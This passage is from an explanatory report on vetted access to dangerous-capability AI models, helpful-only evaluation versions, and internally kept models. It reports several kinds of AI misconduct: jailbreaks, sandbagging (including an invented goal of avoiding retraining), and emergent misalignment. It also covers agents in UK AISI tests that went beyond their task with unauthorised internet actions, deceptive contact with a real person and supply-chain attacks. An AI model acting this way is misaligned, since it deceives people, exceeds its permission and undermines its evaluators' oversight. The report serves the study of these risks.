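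Red Team applicants have to show a professional record as well. A testing firm can offer a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with certificates in offensive security, public information about its services, and a recent client reference or similar document. A company's own red team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry.

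Organisations must also formally declare that they have certain security controls. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and API keys that the organisation replaces at least every seven days. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use the model, and anyone who copies it can use the model too until it expires. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys in this tier and will require login methods that resist phishing, such as a physical security key that does not work on a fake login page. Red Team Access already requires such logins, as well as company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff.

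Most of these controls guard against an outsider who steals an honest customer's access. They do little about a dishonest customer, so Anthropic also monitors what approved users do. It retains data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, and people may review conversations that automated checks have flagged. Some organisations are exempt. Anthropic also plans to offer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the records on infrastructure that the customer controls. Automated monitoring continues, but the customer does any human review by default, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. This suits a bank with confidential code, but a dishonest customer would be reviewing its own conduct, so Anthropic would have to rely on the automated checks and on having chosen its customers well.

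Approval covers only the organisation's own code, products and systems, plus independent work on reporting flaws. A security firm needs further approval for each service it wants to provide to clients. In the simplest arrangement, its staff operate the model and the client receives only finished reports or repairs. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. Every tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock services offline.

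A rejected applicant may try again after seven days. Anthropic may find an organisation ineligible for several reasons, including that it could be legally compelled to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, but it does not ban them. Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, took part in the earlier limited programme, and on 30 November Anthropic opened applications to US public-sector security teams through a government section of Amazon's cloud.

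### OpenAI's Daybreak

Any adult, company or government may apply for Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's lower tier. The upper tier, Daybreak Red, includes the models with special security training and is open to businesses, with occasional exceptions for individuals. Customers need separate approval, in addition to Red access, to use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI checks the customer's security setup before switching the model on. It accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list, so a thief who copied a customer's key would also have to get inside the customer's network to use it.

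Anthropic tells applicants for its Red Team tier which documents would support their case. OpenAI describes broader criteria: identity, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion favours established companies over newcomers with equally honest purposes. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

Approved organisations may not resell Daybreak, build it into a product or open it to outside users. Anyone who wants to serve customers must go through a separate partner programme. Even after approval, reduced refusals are off by default, and an administrator has to enable them for particular people or projects. This helps keep a security team's approval from extending to the whole company.

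### The biology programmes

When OpenAI checks GPT-Rosalind customers, it looks more closely at how the institution is run. During the research preview, OpenAI asked for research with a clear public benefit, a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety. The person submitting the form certified that the information was accurate and then passed a government ID check.

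OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* now lists two tiers, Research and Discovery. The Research tier includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, but OpenAI has opened it to only some of that tier's customers. Discovery offers an older model for everyday tasks such as analysing data and planning experiments. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, which suggests that it sees less need to monitor customers it has vetted more thoroughly. Both tiers cover only internal work by authorised staff. University labs in the United States can apply through their principal investigator under a separate academic plan.

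Researchers who need only OpenAI's general models can apply for a different programme. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires customers to report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. If someone uses a customer's credentials in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs. OpenAI may also end access without a refund. These terms give a university or drug company good reason to supervise its staff, but they would not deter a terrorist group with a front company, so the contract is effective only alongside the identity checks.

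Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and reported in late August that it had enrolled the first participants. Each of Anthropic's two programmes loosens the safeguards in only one field, so a company that needs access in both fields has to qualify twice.

### The US government as a second gatekeeper

On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government export-control directive. Export controls limit what a company may send abroad or share with foreigners. The directive required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for all customers to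 comply. It presumably had no quick way to sort users by nationality.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI. It advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationalities.

The letter did not give details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read particular code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and reported that it had found a few minor, already known flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. It added that recalling a model over such a narrow finding would stop almost all new releases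 if the same standard applied to every developer. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, but wants a law that makes the process transparent and bases it on technical facts.

This is Anthropic's own account of evidence that the government gave it only verbally, and officials may have had better grounds. If the account is right, the remedy suited the problem poorly, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and most foreign customers had no wish to attack anyone. Officials may have used export law simply because it was the quickest power available.

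Two weeks later the government partly reversed the order. Commerce Secretary Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted defenders while Fable 5 stayed offline, Constantin (2026) reported on 27 June in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*. Restoring the model with fewer safeguards first makes sense if officials were worried about jailbreaks. Approved defenders don't need to jailbreak it, whereas Fable 5, the public model, has to withstand attempts by strangers.

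The government later lifted the controls on both models, and Turner reported that Anthropic was preparing to restore Fable 5 worldwide. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations, according to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*. In September, Mythos 5.1 also became available only to US organisations at first, while Anthropic worked with the government on admitting others in the US and abroad.

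The US government has remained involved in these decisions since the directive ended. Anthropic reviews every new application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government", but it is unclear from this phrase whether officials have a veto. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic is also expanding Glasswing alongside US government partners. Applicants from outside the United States therefore have to satisfy Anthropic and, in the most sensitive cases, the US government.

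### The argument for restricting access

The case for keeping a model from the public rests on four premises: the model's abilities are dangerous in some people's hands, vetting can tell those people from the rest, the restriction gives defenders time they can use, and access does not leak to people the developer never approved. These premises need not hold perfectly, but a serious failure of any one would undo much of the benefit.

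#### Dangerous abilities

Mythos Preview's large improvement at writing exploits is good evidence that the danger was real when Anthropic first withheld the model. But the case for restricting it depends on how much it adds to what attackers can already get elsewhere, since the restriction protects nobody if a public model can do the same job.

Anthropic itself made this point in June, when it argued that GPT-5.5 could match what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done. This is consistent with its earlier warnings, because the demonstration involved finding simple, known flaws, which is far easier than building a working attack on a well-defended browser. But the demonstration shows that "cybersecurity" is too broad a category to restrict as a whole. Anthropic seems to have accepted this by September, when it let the public use Fable 5.1 to find flaws but not to write exploits for them.

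There is also some evidence from November about what a restricted model adds. According to Help Net Security, an unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tested. At least one other model had found each of the rest, so an attacker without Mythos could have found many of the same bugs, provided those other models were open to the public and did not refuse the requests. But the bugs that only Mythos found are valuable to an attacker because defenders with ordinary tools will have missed them too. The figure comes from one firm and covers only finding bugs, and the gap in writing exploits could be larger or smaller.

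#### Telling applicants apart

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people apply for access and 0.5% of them are malicious. Vetting stops 95% of the malicious applicants but wrongly rejects 10% of the honest ones.

| | Malicious | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 50 | 9,950 |
| Approved | 2.5 | 8,955 |
| Rejected | 47.5 | 995 |

The half-people are averages over many such rounds. The malicious share of approved users is:

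2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 8,955) ≈ 0.028%

With vetting, about one approved user in 3,600 is malicious, compared with one in 200 if the developer had approved everyone. But vetting also turns away about 21 honest applicants for every malicious one it stops.

Now suppose the developer adopts stricter rules, which stop 99% of malicious applicants but reject 20% of honest ones. On average it now approves 0.5 malicious applicants instead of 2.5, and it rejects 1,990 honest ones instead of 995. For each additional attacker it stops, it rejects nearly 500 more honest defenders. That could be justified for a tool that writes exploits for power grids, where one attacker might do enormous damage, but it would not be for a tool that helps to analyse malware. This is the best argument for several tiers, with stricter checks only where the possible harm is greater.

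Anthropic's rule on reapplying also changes the result. If everyone who is rejected applies once more, and the second decision is independent of the first, the number of honest applicants left out falls from 995 to about 100, while the number of malicious applicants who get in rises from 2.5 to about 4.9. In practice the decisions would not be independent, because Anthropic could compare the two applications. Reapplying probably helps honest applicants more than the example implies, as long as reviewers notice when the same person returns with a more convincing story.

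Even the developers cannot easily know the real rates, because a malicious applicant who passes looks like any other customer until the misuse begins. Vetting also measures intention only indirectly. A passport shows who someone is, and a testing certificate shows that they have the skills for the job, but a capable criminal may have those skills too. Requirements such as a year-old business registration make a false identity harder to set up, though they would deter a casual attacker more than an intelligence service. Monitoring after approval matters as much as vetting, because the approved customer is often an organisation with dozens of users, any of whom could abuse the access.

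#### Time for defenders

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. If that forecast was right, defenders had until some time between December 2026 and June 2027 to prepare. Anthropic had a reason to stress the urgency, since it was explaining its own programme, but even 12 months is short for a large software project.

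Defenders have used the time to find many flaws. The first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious or critical flaws in about two months. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) reports that some of the programme's members found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds between April and July. Booz Allen had one analyst review eight working systems in twelve days, which the company says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

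Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone repairs it and they install the repair. Anthropic said in June that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. An article in Fortune (2026) had already raised the worry in April that AI finds and exploits flaws too quickly for defenders to keep up. Suppose a partner finds a flaw in the second month, publishes a repair in the fifth, and most users install it in the tenth. If attackers get a comparable model in the eighth month, most users are still exposed. The number of repaired and updated systems would therefore be a much better measure of the head start than the number of flaws found.

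The developers' own releases also shorten defenders' head start. Glasswing partners had models of this class to themselves for about nine weeks before Fable 5 reached the public. A week before that launch, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for general access and knew of no one else who had. Fable's classifiers have kept the public from using the model to write exploits, and they also blocked most searches for flaws until version 5.1 arrived in September. Defenders therefore had a lead of nearly five months in finding flaws, and they still have a lead in testing those flaws with exploits. This extra time is useful, though much of it went on working through the backlog.

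#### Keeping access from leaking

Access restrictions can fail. On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised people had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. The members met in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where they collected information about unreleased AI models. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. According to The Next Web's summary, they had apparently guessed the model's web address from the format Anthropic used for its other models.

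Besides guessing, the group had help from a member who worked for an outside contractor to Anthropic and already had some access, according to Fortune (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The group also used information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models. It had reportedly not used Mythos for cyberattacks, but it was still using the model when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

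The group got in within hours through a supplier whose staff had never gone through the vetting for Glasswing partners. It kept its access for two weeks, so any monitoring of that route failed to stop it. The group had Mythos before the US government's cyber-defence agency did (Tech Brew, 2026). Its members were reportedly curious rather than hostile, but a spy service could have used the same route and would not have contacted a journalist.

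The damage was limited because the group reached a model running on somebody else's computers, where the operator can change the address or cancel an account. Stolen weights would be far worse because nobody could take them back. The later rules on short-lived keys, company devices and approved network addresses make casual sharing harder. They do not remove the risk of a contractor deliberately misusing a legitimate login, and more people are getting logins as the programmes expand.

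Overall, the evidence favours restricting a narrow set of abilities for a limited time. There is a good case for restricting the ability to write exploits, where the danger is clearest and which most defenders can do without. The case for restricting the ability to find flaws is much weaker, because nearly every defender needs it and other models increasingly do it well.

### Who is left out

Restricting access puts honest people outside the programmes at a disadvantage. Axios describes Anthropic and OpenAI as a new centre of power in cybersecurity, where access to models now gives companies an advantage that once came from staff, data and equipment. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced tools, but in June about 200 organisations had them.

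Access restrictions affect small defenders most, because they rarely have accreditations or a contact at an AI company, yet attackers with automated tools can reach them as easily as anyone else. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says that frontier models were unavailable to the people responding to the summer attack by OpenAI's escaped models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He credits Daybreak Blue with fixing that gap. Even a two-day application is too slow for someone already under attack, so defenders have to apply beforehand.

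The developers have responded by widening access. Independent researchers can apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, and Claude's Enterprise customers can scan their code with Mythos without joining a programme. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announces $35 million in credits for organisations that repair open-source software. These measures address much of the objection for routine defence, but independent penetration testers, however skilled, still cannot apply on their own for either company's upper tiers.

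The objection from other countries is harder to answer. Glasswing's June expansion reached more than 15 of them, but ten days later the export-control directive cut off foreign users from the newest Mythos model, however they used it. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to admit more organisations abroad. A foreign power company can do little to speed up that process and has no vote in the US, whose officials take part in it. Foreign users benefit when an American partner fixes shared software, but nobody in that arrangement is responsible for code written and used only in, say, Brazil.

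Security companies have a different complaint, because the firms that control access also compete with them. Anthropic began using Mythos in its own product, Claude Security, in August. It was also working with selected partners to build the model into their tools, but in October it was not yet reviewing applications from other companies that wanted to sell products based on its restricted models. By December it was accepting applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. That condition is sound on safety grounds, because a product that passed on any request would let customers bypass the vetting, and Claude Security has a similar limit. But it does not explain why Anthropic's product had to come months before its competitors'.

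As Axios observes, selective access lets the companies both limit dangerous abilities and make money from them. Anthropic says it always meant the limits to be temporary and is expanding access as its safeguards improve, and its record since June largely supports this. Even so, an unsuccessful applicant can only reapply to the same company, which may also be a competitor. Adding the US government to the review of the highest tier does not solve that problem, because officials assess risks to national security, and a rejected company's complaint may be about competition.

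## Helpful-only models and the people who handle them

Approved customers use models with fewer safeguards for their own work, while developers and evaluators use helpful-only models mainly to find out what a model could do for someone if no safeguards stopped them.

### What a refusal hides

When a model refuses a dangerous question, an evaluator cannot tell whether it could have answered. Suppose an evaluator puts the same 100 dangerous questions to a public model and to its helpful-only version, with these invented results:

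| | Public model | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 70 | 0 |
| Answered correctly | 25 | 80 |
| Answered wrongly | 5 | 20 |

The public model's 25 correct answers measure what a person would get by simply asking, and its 70 refusals measure how often its safeguards block an answer. The helpful-only version's 80 correct answers measure ability, which the public model's figures do not, and they also estimate what an attacker could get by defeating every safeguard. The difference of 55 correct answers is the help that the safeguards block when someone simply asks.

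Suppose a public model answers 30 of 100 test questions, gets 25 right and refuses the other 70, while its helpful-only version gets 80 of the 100 right. An evaluator without the helpful-only version might score the public model on only the 30 questions it answered. The result, 83%, would be close to the helpful-only version's 80%, but only by coincidence, because models tend to refuse the most dangerous questions, which may be harder or easier than the rest. If the helpful-only version got the same 25 right, it also solved 55 of the 70 refused questions, or 79%. With a different set of questions, it might have solved 20% or 95% of the refused ones, and the public model's results would have been the same.

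### How developers make one

A developer can try to make a helpful-only model by leaving refusals out of post-training. But developers may teach helpfulness and refusal together, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, so there may be no earlier version without refusals. Even a model trained without refusals may refuse. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, Khursheed, Sosis and Roger taught base models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics problems. Some of the resulting models still often refused harmful requests, perhaps because their pretraining text contained many refusals by AI assistants.

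Developers can instead train the refusals away. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with answers that comply, and adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a grader rewards those that comply. Another technique, abliteration, edits the weights directly to remove the internal pattern linked to refusing.

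Outsiders can also make helpful-only versions of models with open weights. In *Jinx*, Zhao and Dong (2025) applied what they call a relatively simple recipe to several such models and released the results, because the leading companies kept their own helpful-only models private. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B refused 89% of a set of harmful requests, and the Jinx version refused none. Its score fell from 66.9% to 62.6% on graduate-level science questions and from 87.1% to 80.1% in mathematics. Zhao and Dong describe such losses as minor. That is fair for Qwen3-14B, which lost less than half a point in mathematics, but the smaller Qwen3-8B lost nearly 12 points, so a helpful-only version can be noticeably less capable than the model it came from.

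### Which developers test such versions

Anthropic's practice is the best documented. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, describes tests of several helpful-only snapshots, several snapshots with ordinary safety training, and the final release candidate.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, compared the published safety tests of eight developers. It mentioned helpful-only versions for Anthropic alone, in the biological tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It described tests by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI without mentioning such versions, and it listed no biological, chemical or cybersecurity tests for DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

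A comparison of this kind can show what developers report but not everything they do. OpenAI makes helpful-only models, since it used a helpful-only version of o3-mini in a published experiment. Bowen and colleagues also say the system card for OpenAI's o1 gives detailed results from before and after safeguards were applied. More developers probably test helpful-only versions than report doing so.

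### Side effects of removing refusals

Removing refusals can change much more than whether a model refuses. Khursheed and colleagues tested five existing models: helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, the Jinx version of Qwen3-32B, and an abliterated version of Qwen3.5.

| Unwanted trait | Test | Models that showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Ordinary questions that do not ask for anything harmful | Jinx often; Sonnet 4 and abliterated Qwen less |
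| Leftover refusals | Harmful requests | Sonnet 4.5, and to some extent Opus 4.5 |
| Regret | Questions about a harmful answer the model has just given | Jinx, Sonnet 4.5 |
| Support for delusions | Messages from a user who expresses a delusion | All except Sonnet 4.5 |
| Sandbagging | Arithmetic in which a high score would work against an assigned goal | Opus 4.5, more than its ordinary version |
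| Failure to refuse when told to | Harmful requests, after an instruction to refuse them | Most |
| Strongly pro-government answers about China | Politically sensitive questions | Jinx, abliterated Qwen |

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Jinx recommended crimes to users and expressed a wish for world domination. Sonnet 4 showed the problem much more rarely, usually by saying it would prefer fewer restrictions so that it could help people better. This is milder, but Khursheed and colleagues warn that the same preference could be very dangerous in a highly capable model.

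Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. The ordinary Opus 4.5 often recognised an arithmetic exercise as a test and rejected its premise, while the helpful-only version put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. This matters because evaluators use helpful-only models to measure how well a model can do.

The developers have not published how they trained these versions, so the study could not trace the differences to their causes. Khursheed and colleagues trained their own versions from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models, using harmful requests with compliant answers and some mathematics problems to preserve ability. These models showed many of the same faults and generally became more misaligned as training went on. When the researchers replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless material, the models did not become seriously misaligned, so the harmful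 examples seem to have caused the problem, rather than fine-tuning in general.

OpenAI found a similar result when it rewarded o3-mini for giving incorrect information or writing insecure code. The misalignment that followed was strongest in the helpful-only version. Training a model to refuse may partly protect it against such misalignment.

Khursheed and colleagues then tried to give the models a consistent character. They wrote a constitution for a model that complies with harmful requests by design, and added questions and answers about it to the training data. For some models, they also generated training documents based on the constitution. Both methods kept compliance high while reducing misalignment and expressions of regret. The models also became better at refusing when instructed to.

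The remedies were incomplete. The models still supported users' delusions, and those trained on the documents sandbagged more, occasionally even when nobody had given them a goal. In those cases, their written reasoning included an invented goal, such as avoiding retraining. The study also tested for misalignment that might appear only after a trigger, by asking the models questions about power straight after harmful requests. The document-trained models got slightly worse but remained much less misaligned than the other helpful-only models. The remedies were tried only on fairly small models, so it is unclear how well they would work on a model like Mythos 5.

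### Using one as a stand-in for the public model

A helpful-only model is a reasonable stand-in for measuring ability, but its score is best treated as a minimum. In the invented example, suppose the helpful-only version had refused 10 of the 100 questions and still answered 80 correctly. It would then have solved 80 of the 90 it attempted, or 89%, so a reported ability of 80% would probably be too low. Sandbagging and a general loss of skill would also lower the score. An evaluator can look for these problems by counting the remaining refusals and giving both versions the same harmless tests. If the helpful-only version does worse on the harmless tests, it has probably lost ability on the dangerous ones too.

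A helpful-only model is a poor guide to how the public model tends to behave. Jinx's stated wish for world domination reveals little about Qwen3-32B, because the training that removed the refusals may have introduced it. A well-behaved public model can also have a badly behaved helpful-only version. Evaluators therefore need to test for deception and similar tendencies on the version that people will use, as Anthropic does by including the final release candidate in its tests.

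Staff who use helpful-only models for other work face the same problem. Some developers might want to use one to help train new models with different values, because an ordinary model could resist the task. A helpful-only model that sandbags or agrees with everything would be risky for that work.

### The case for reporting results before and after safeguards

In March 2025 Bowen and colleagues argued that developers should report two kinds of results for every frontier model. One would come from a version that refuses nothing and the other from the version with its safeguards. They argued that the combination leads to different decisions:

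| | Public version refuses reliably | Public version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Low risk, perhaps even with open weights | Acceptable for now, but a stronger model will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability found | Offer only through controlled access, and protect the weights | Strengthen the safeguards before any release |

Both results are needed to place a model in the right cell, because either one alone gives only its row or column. If a developer reported only strong refusals, for example, readers could not tell whether theft of the weights would be disastrous or only embarrassing for the developer.

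Their experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that seemed innocent enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as open-ended requests, filtered them down to the 39 most clearly unsafe, and counted how often each model complied.

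| Model | Chemistry questions correct | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge, but GPT-4o complied several times as often. A report on ability alone would not have shown this difference. In a later summary in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) sorted the models using limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which they stressed were arbitrary. Raising the knowledge limit to 80% would make all four models acceptable on ability, although GPT-4o's refusals would still need work. With 39 requests, a compliance rate of 10–15% represents four to six answers, too few to rank the three more cautious models.

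One objection to the proposal is that a single good argument for safety should be enough. If a model cannot help anyone make a weapon, how often it refuses hardly matters. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing refusals on a weak model shows whether the safeguards are ready for a stronger one. This reply is convincing if the next model will use the same safeguards, but less so if the developer replaces them. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with each successive launch since February 2026.

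Critics also argue that tests of ability miss what better prompting could bring out. The paper accepts this and treats the scores as minimums. It also concedes that its proposal is aimed at misuse by people and does little to detect a model with harmful goals of its own. The security objection matters more in practice. A developer that makes a helpful-only version just to report on it creates a target for theft, and strict access rules reduce that risk but do not remove it. But a developer that already makes such versions for its own tests adds little risk by reporting the results.

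Separating results into "before" and "after" has also become too coarse, because OpenAI now describes trained refusals, system-level classifiers and later detection of misuse as separate layers. Three figures would be more useful than two: one for the helpful-only version, one for the public model without classifiers, and one for the complete product. OpenAI's completion test covered the last two for GPT-5.6 Sol but not a helpful-only version. GPT-5.6-Cyber is only a rough substitute for one because OpenAI also trained it for security work. Even if developers should produce these figures, it doesn't follow that they should publish them.

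### Who gets to handle them

Helpful-only models are mainly tools for a developer's own staff, who use them to attack and check other models. Some outside researchers also get access. Khursheed and colleagues tested the three Claude versions through fellowship programmes, one of which Anthropic runs. Government institutes and private evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular also test frontier models, though not necessarily versions without refusals. In early 2025 Bowen and colleagues found that outside evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards on.

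*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) notes that companies signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise evaluators sufficient access to do their work, including, where appropriate, access to model versions without safeguards. But the code does not define "sufficient access", so a developer and an evaluator can disagree about what it requires.

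Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, after three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts in all. They distinguish black-box access, in which an evaluator can only send requests and read answers, from white-box access, which includes the weights and training data. Grey-box access lies in between and may include permission to fine-tune the model. They rate the risks of each form of access as low, medium or high.

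| What the evaluator can reach | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | Getting round its safeguards |
| The weights, to read | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| The weights, to change | Tampering; removal of safeguards; use in real attacks; access that outlasts the test |
| System settings | None |
| Training data | Copying the developer's methods; accidental exposure |
| Test results | Accidental exposure |
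| Connected tools | Access that outlasts the test |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen logins; access that outlasts the test |

The ratings are expert judgements, which the paper calls indicative. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in emphasising the risks of outside access, although the paper also argues that too little access weakens evaluations. The paper covers testing of closed models by private evaluators and independent researchers, but not by government regulators.

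These categories do not fit helpful-only models very well, because they describe how much of a model an evaluator can inspect, not which safeguards it still has. Someone who can only send requests to a helpful-only model has the shallowest access, yet has everything that a successful jailbreak would provide. The paper rates the risk of real-world misuse from this kind of access as medium, but high would be more sensible for a helpful-only version of a very capable model.

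Giving others a copy of the weights also risks a leak. In 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Contractors can also expose material by accident. Hurel and colleagues mention a company working for Anthropic that left a folder of training guidance open to anyone, though there was no evidence of malicious use.

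To limit such risks, the paper recommends logins that expire automatically, records of each session, and secure environments from which nobody can export the weights. Evaluators would also agree to destroy data and report any dangerous ability to the developer within a set number of hours. A limit on the number of requests is harder to justify, because a dangerous ability may appear only after many attempts.

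### The UK Institute's tests without classifiers

The UK AI Security Institute often tests models with their classifiers switched off. These models still have their trained refusals, so they are not helpful-only, but they are closer to what an approved security customer uses.

The Institute made 122 test runs on two cybersecurity challenges from 25 to 28 July 2026, according to its technical paper, which Willison quotes. Scientific American reports that the runs covered seven models. Each ran as an agent, able to use tools and take many steps on its own. OpenAI says the agents had permission to attack a simulated network, but their instructions named several systems as off limits. The Institute gave them live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but did not tell them what else they could or could not do online.

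In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the real internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 across nine runs and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent kept up potentially deceptive contact with a real person, who rejected what it offered. UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no evidence of harm. It is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

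About 8% of the runs went wrong, but this is a poor estimate of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere. Calculating a rate for each model would require knowing how many runs it had, and Mythos 5 may simply have had more opportunities to misbehave. The Institute had opened the internet connection itself, so the agents did not break out of a sandbox. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) places the incident among a growing number of similar disclosures, which makes it harder to dismiss as a quirk of one test.

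The incident also shows a limit of refusal training. Refusals respond to what a user asks for, but the agents were given an authorised task and chose unauthorised means that nobody had requested. Turning the classifiers back on might have stopped some of this behaviour, but it would probably also have blocked much of the legitimate test. A security team with approved access would face the same problem because it also works without those classifiers.

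In September the Institute reported on tests of an early version of GPT-6 Astra, again with the classifiers off but this time entirely in simulation. The Next Web reported that Astra completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack was not part of the instructions, and it went through software that the targets relied on.

This seems to contradict OpenAI's findings. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI's launch announcement said Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in simulation, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such results show.

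The results can be partly reconciled, because the Institute's figures count completed attacks, which depend on skill as well as willingness. If both models attempted the attack in 30% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, they would complete it in 6.3% and about 29% of runs, respectively. Astra could therefore do far more damage than Sol without being more inclined to exceed its task. But Astra's 29.2% completion rate is hard to reconcile with a claim that it never goes beyond its target, unless that claim applies only to the situations OpenAI tested.

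Clearer instructions may greatly reduce how often a model goes outside its permitted scope. MindStudio, a software company, describes simulated tests in which Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. After researchers rewrote the rules to forbid this more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500, or 0.4%. This account is second-hand, but it fits the Institute's view that unclear rules about internet use may have contributed to the July incident. Approved customers can also spell out which systems an agent may touch, but a large security team could easily start 500 runs and, at the lower rate, would still expect about two violations.

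## Models used only inside the company

Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it in April 2026. OpenAI has trained research models that it never intended to release, and in July 2026 agents running on one of them led an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Outsiders have little influence over such models and usually learn about them from the developer.

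### Why developers keep models inside

The most important reason for keeping a model internal is research speed. In April 2025 Stix and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research, argued that AI researchers do the scarcest and most valuable work in an AI company, so a model that can do some of it is especially useful to its own developer. A company with such a model can build the next one sooner, which increases its lead. Stix and colleagues expected that companies might therefore release less.

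This has only partly happened. The first public model of the Mythos class, Claude Fable 5, appeared 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI but still released it to paying customers. Developers evidently still want income from their best models, even when those models are useful for research.

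Some models are experiments that a developer never plans to sell. According to its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI trained the model behind most of the attack to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and only a few staff used it for research. Other models are candidates for release until tests raise doubts about their safety.

A developer may also keep a model internal because it costs too much to run. A model that works on one problem for days uses a lot of computing power, which may be worthwhile for a few researchers but too expensive to offer to millions of customers. The developer may prefer to wait for a cheaper version, and the wait may be short. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

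Another reason to keep a model secret is that competitors can study a public model or train their own on its answers. METR concedes that secrecy also gives a model some protection from thieves, who may not know it exists.

### What became of the unreleased models

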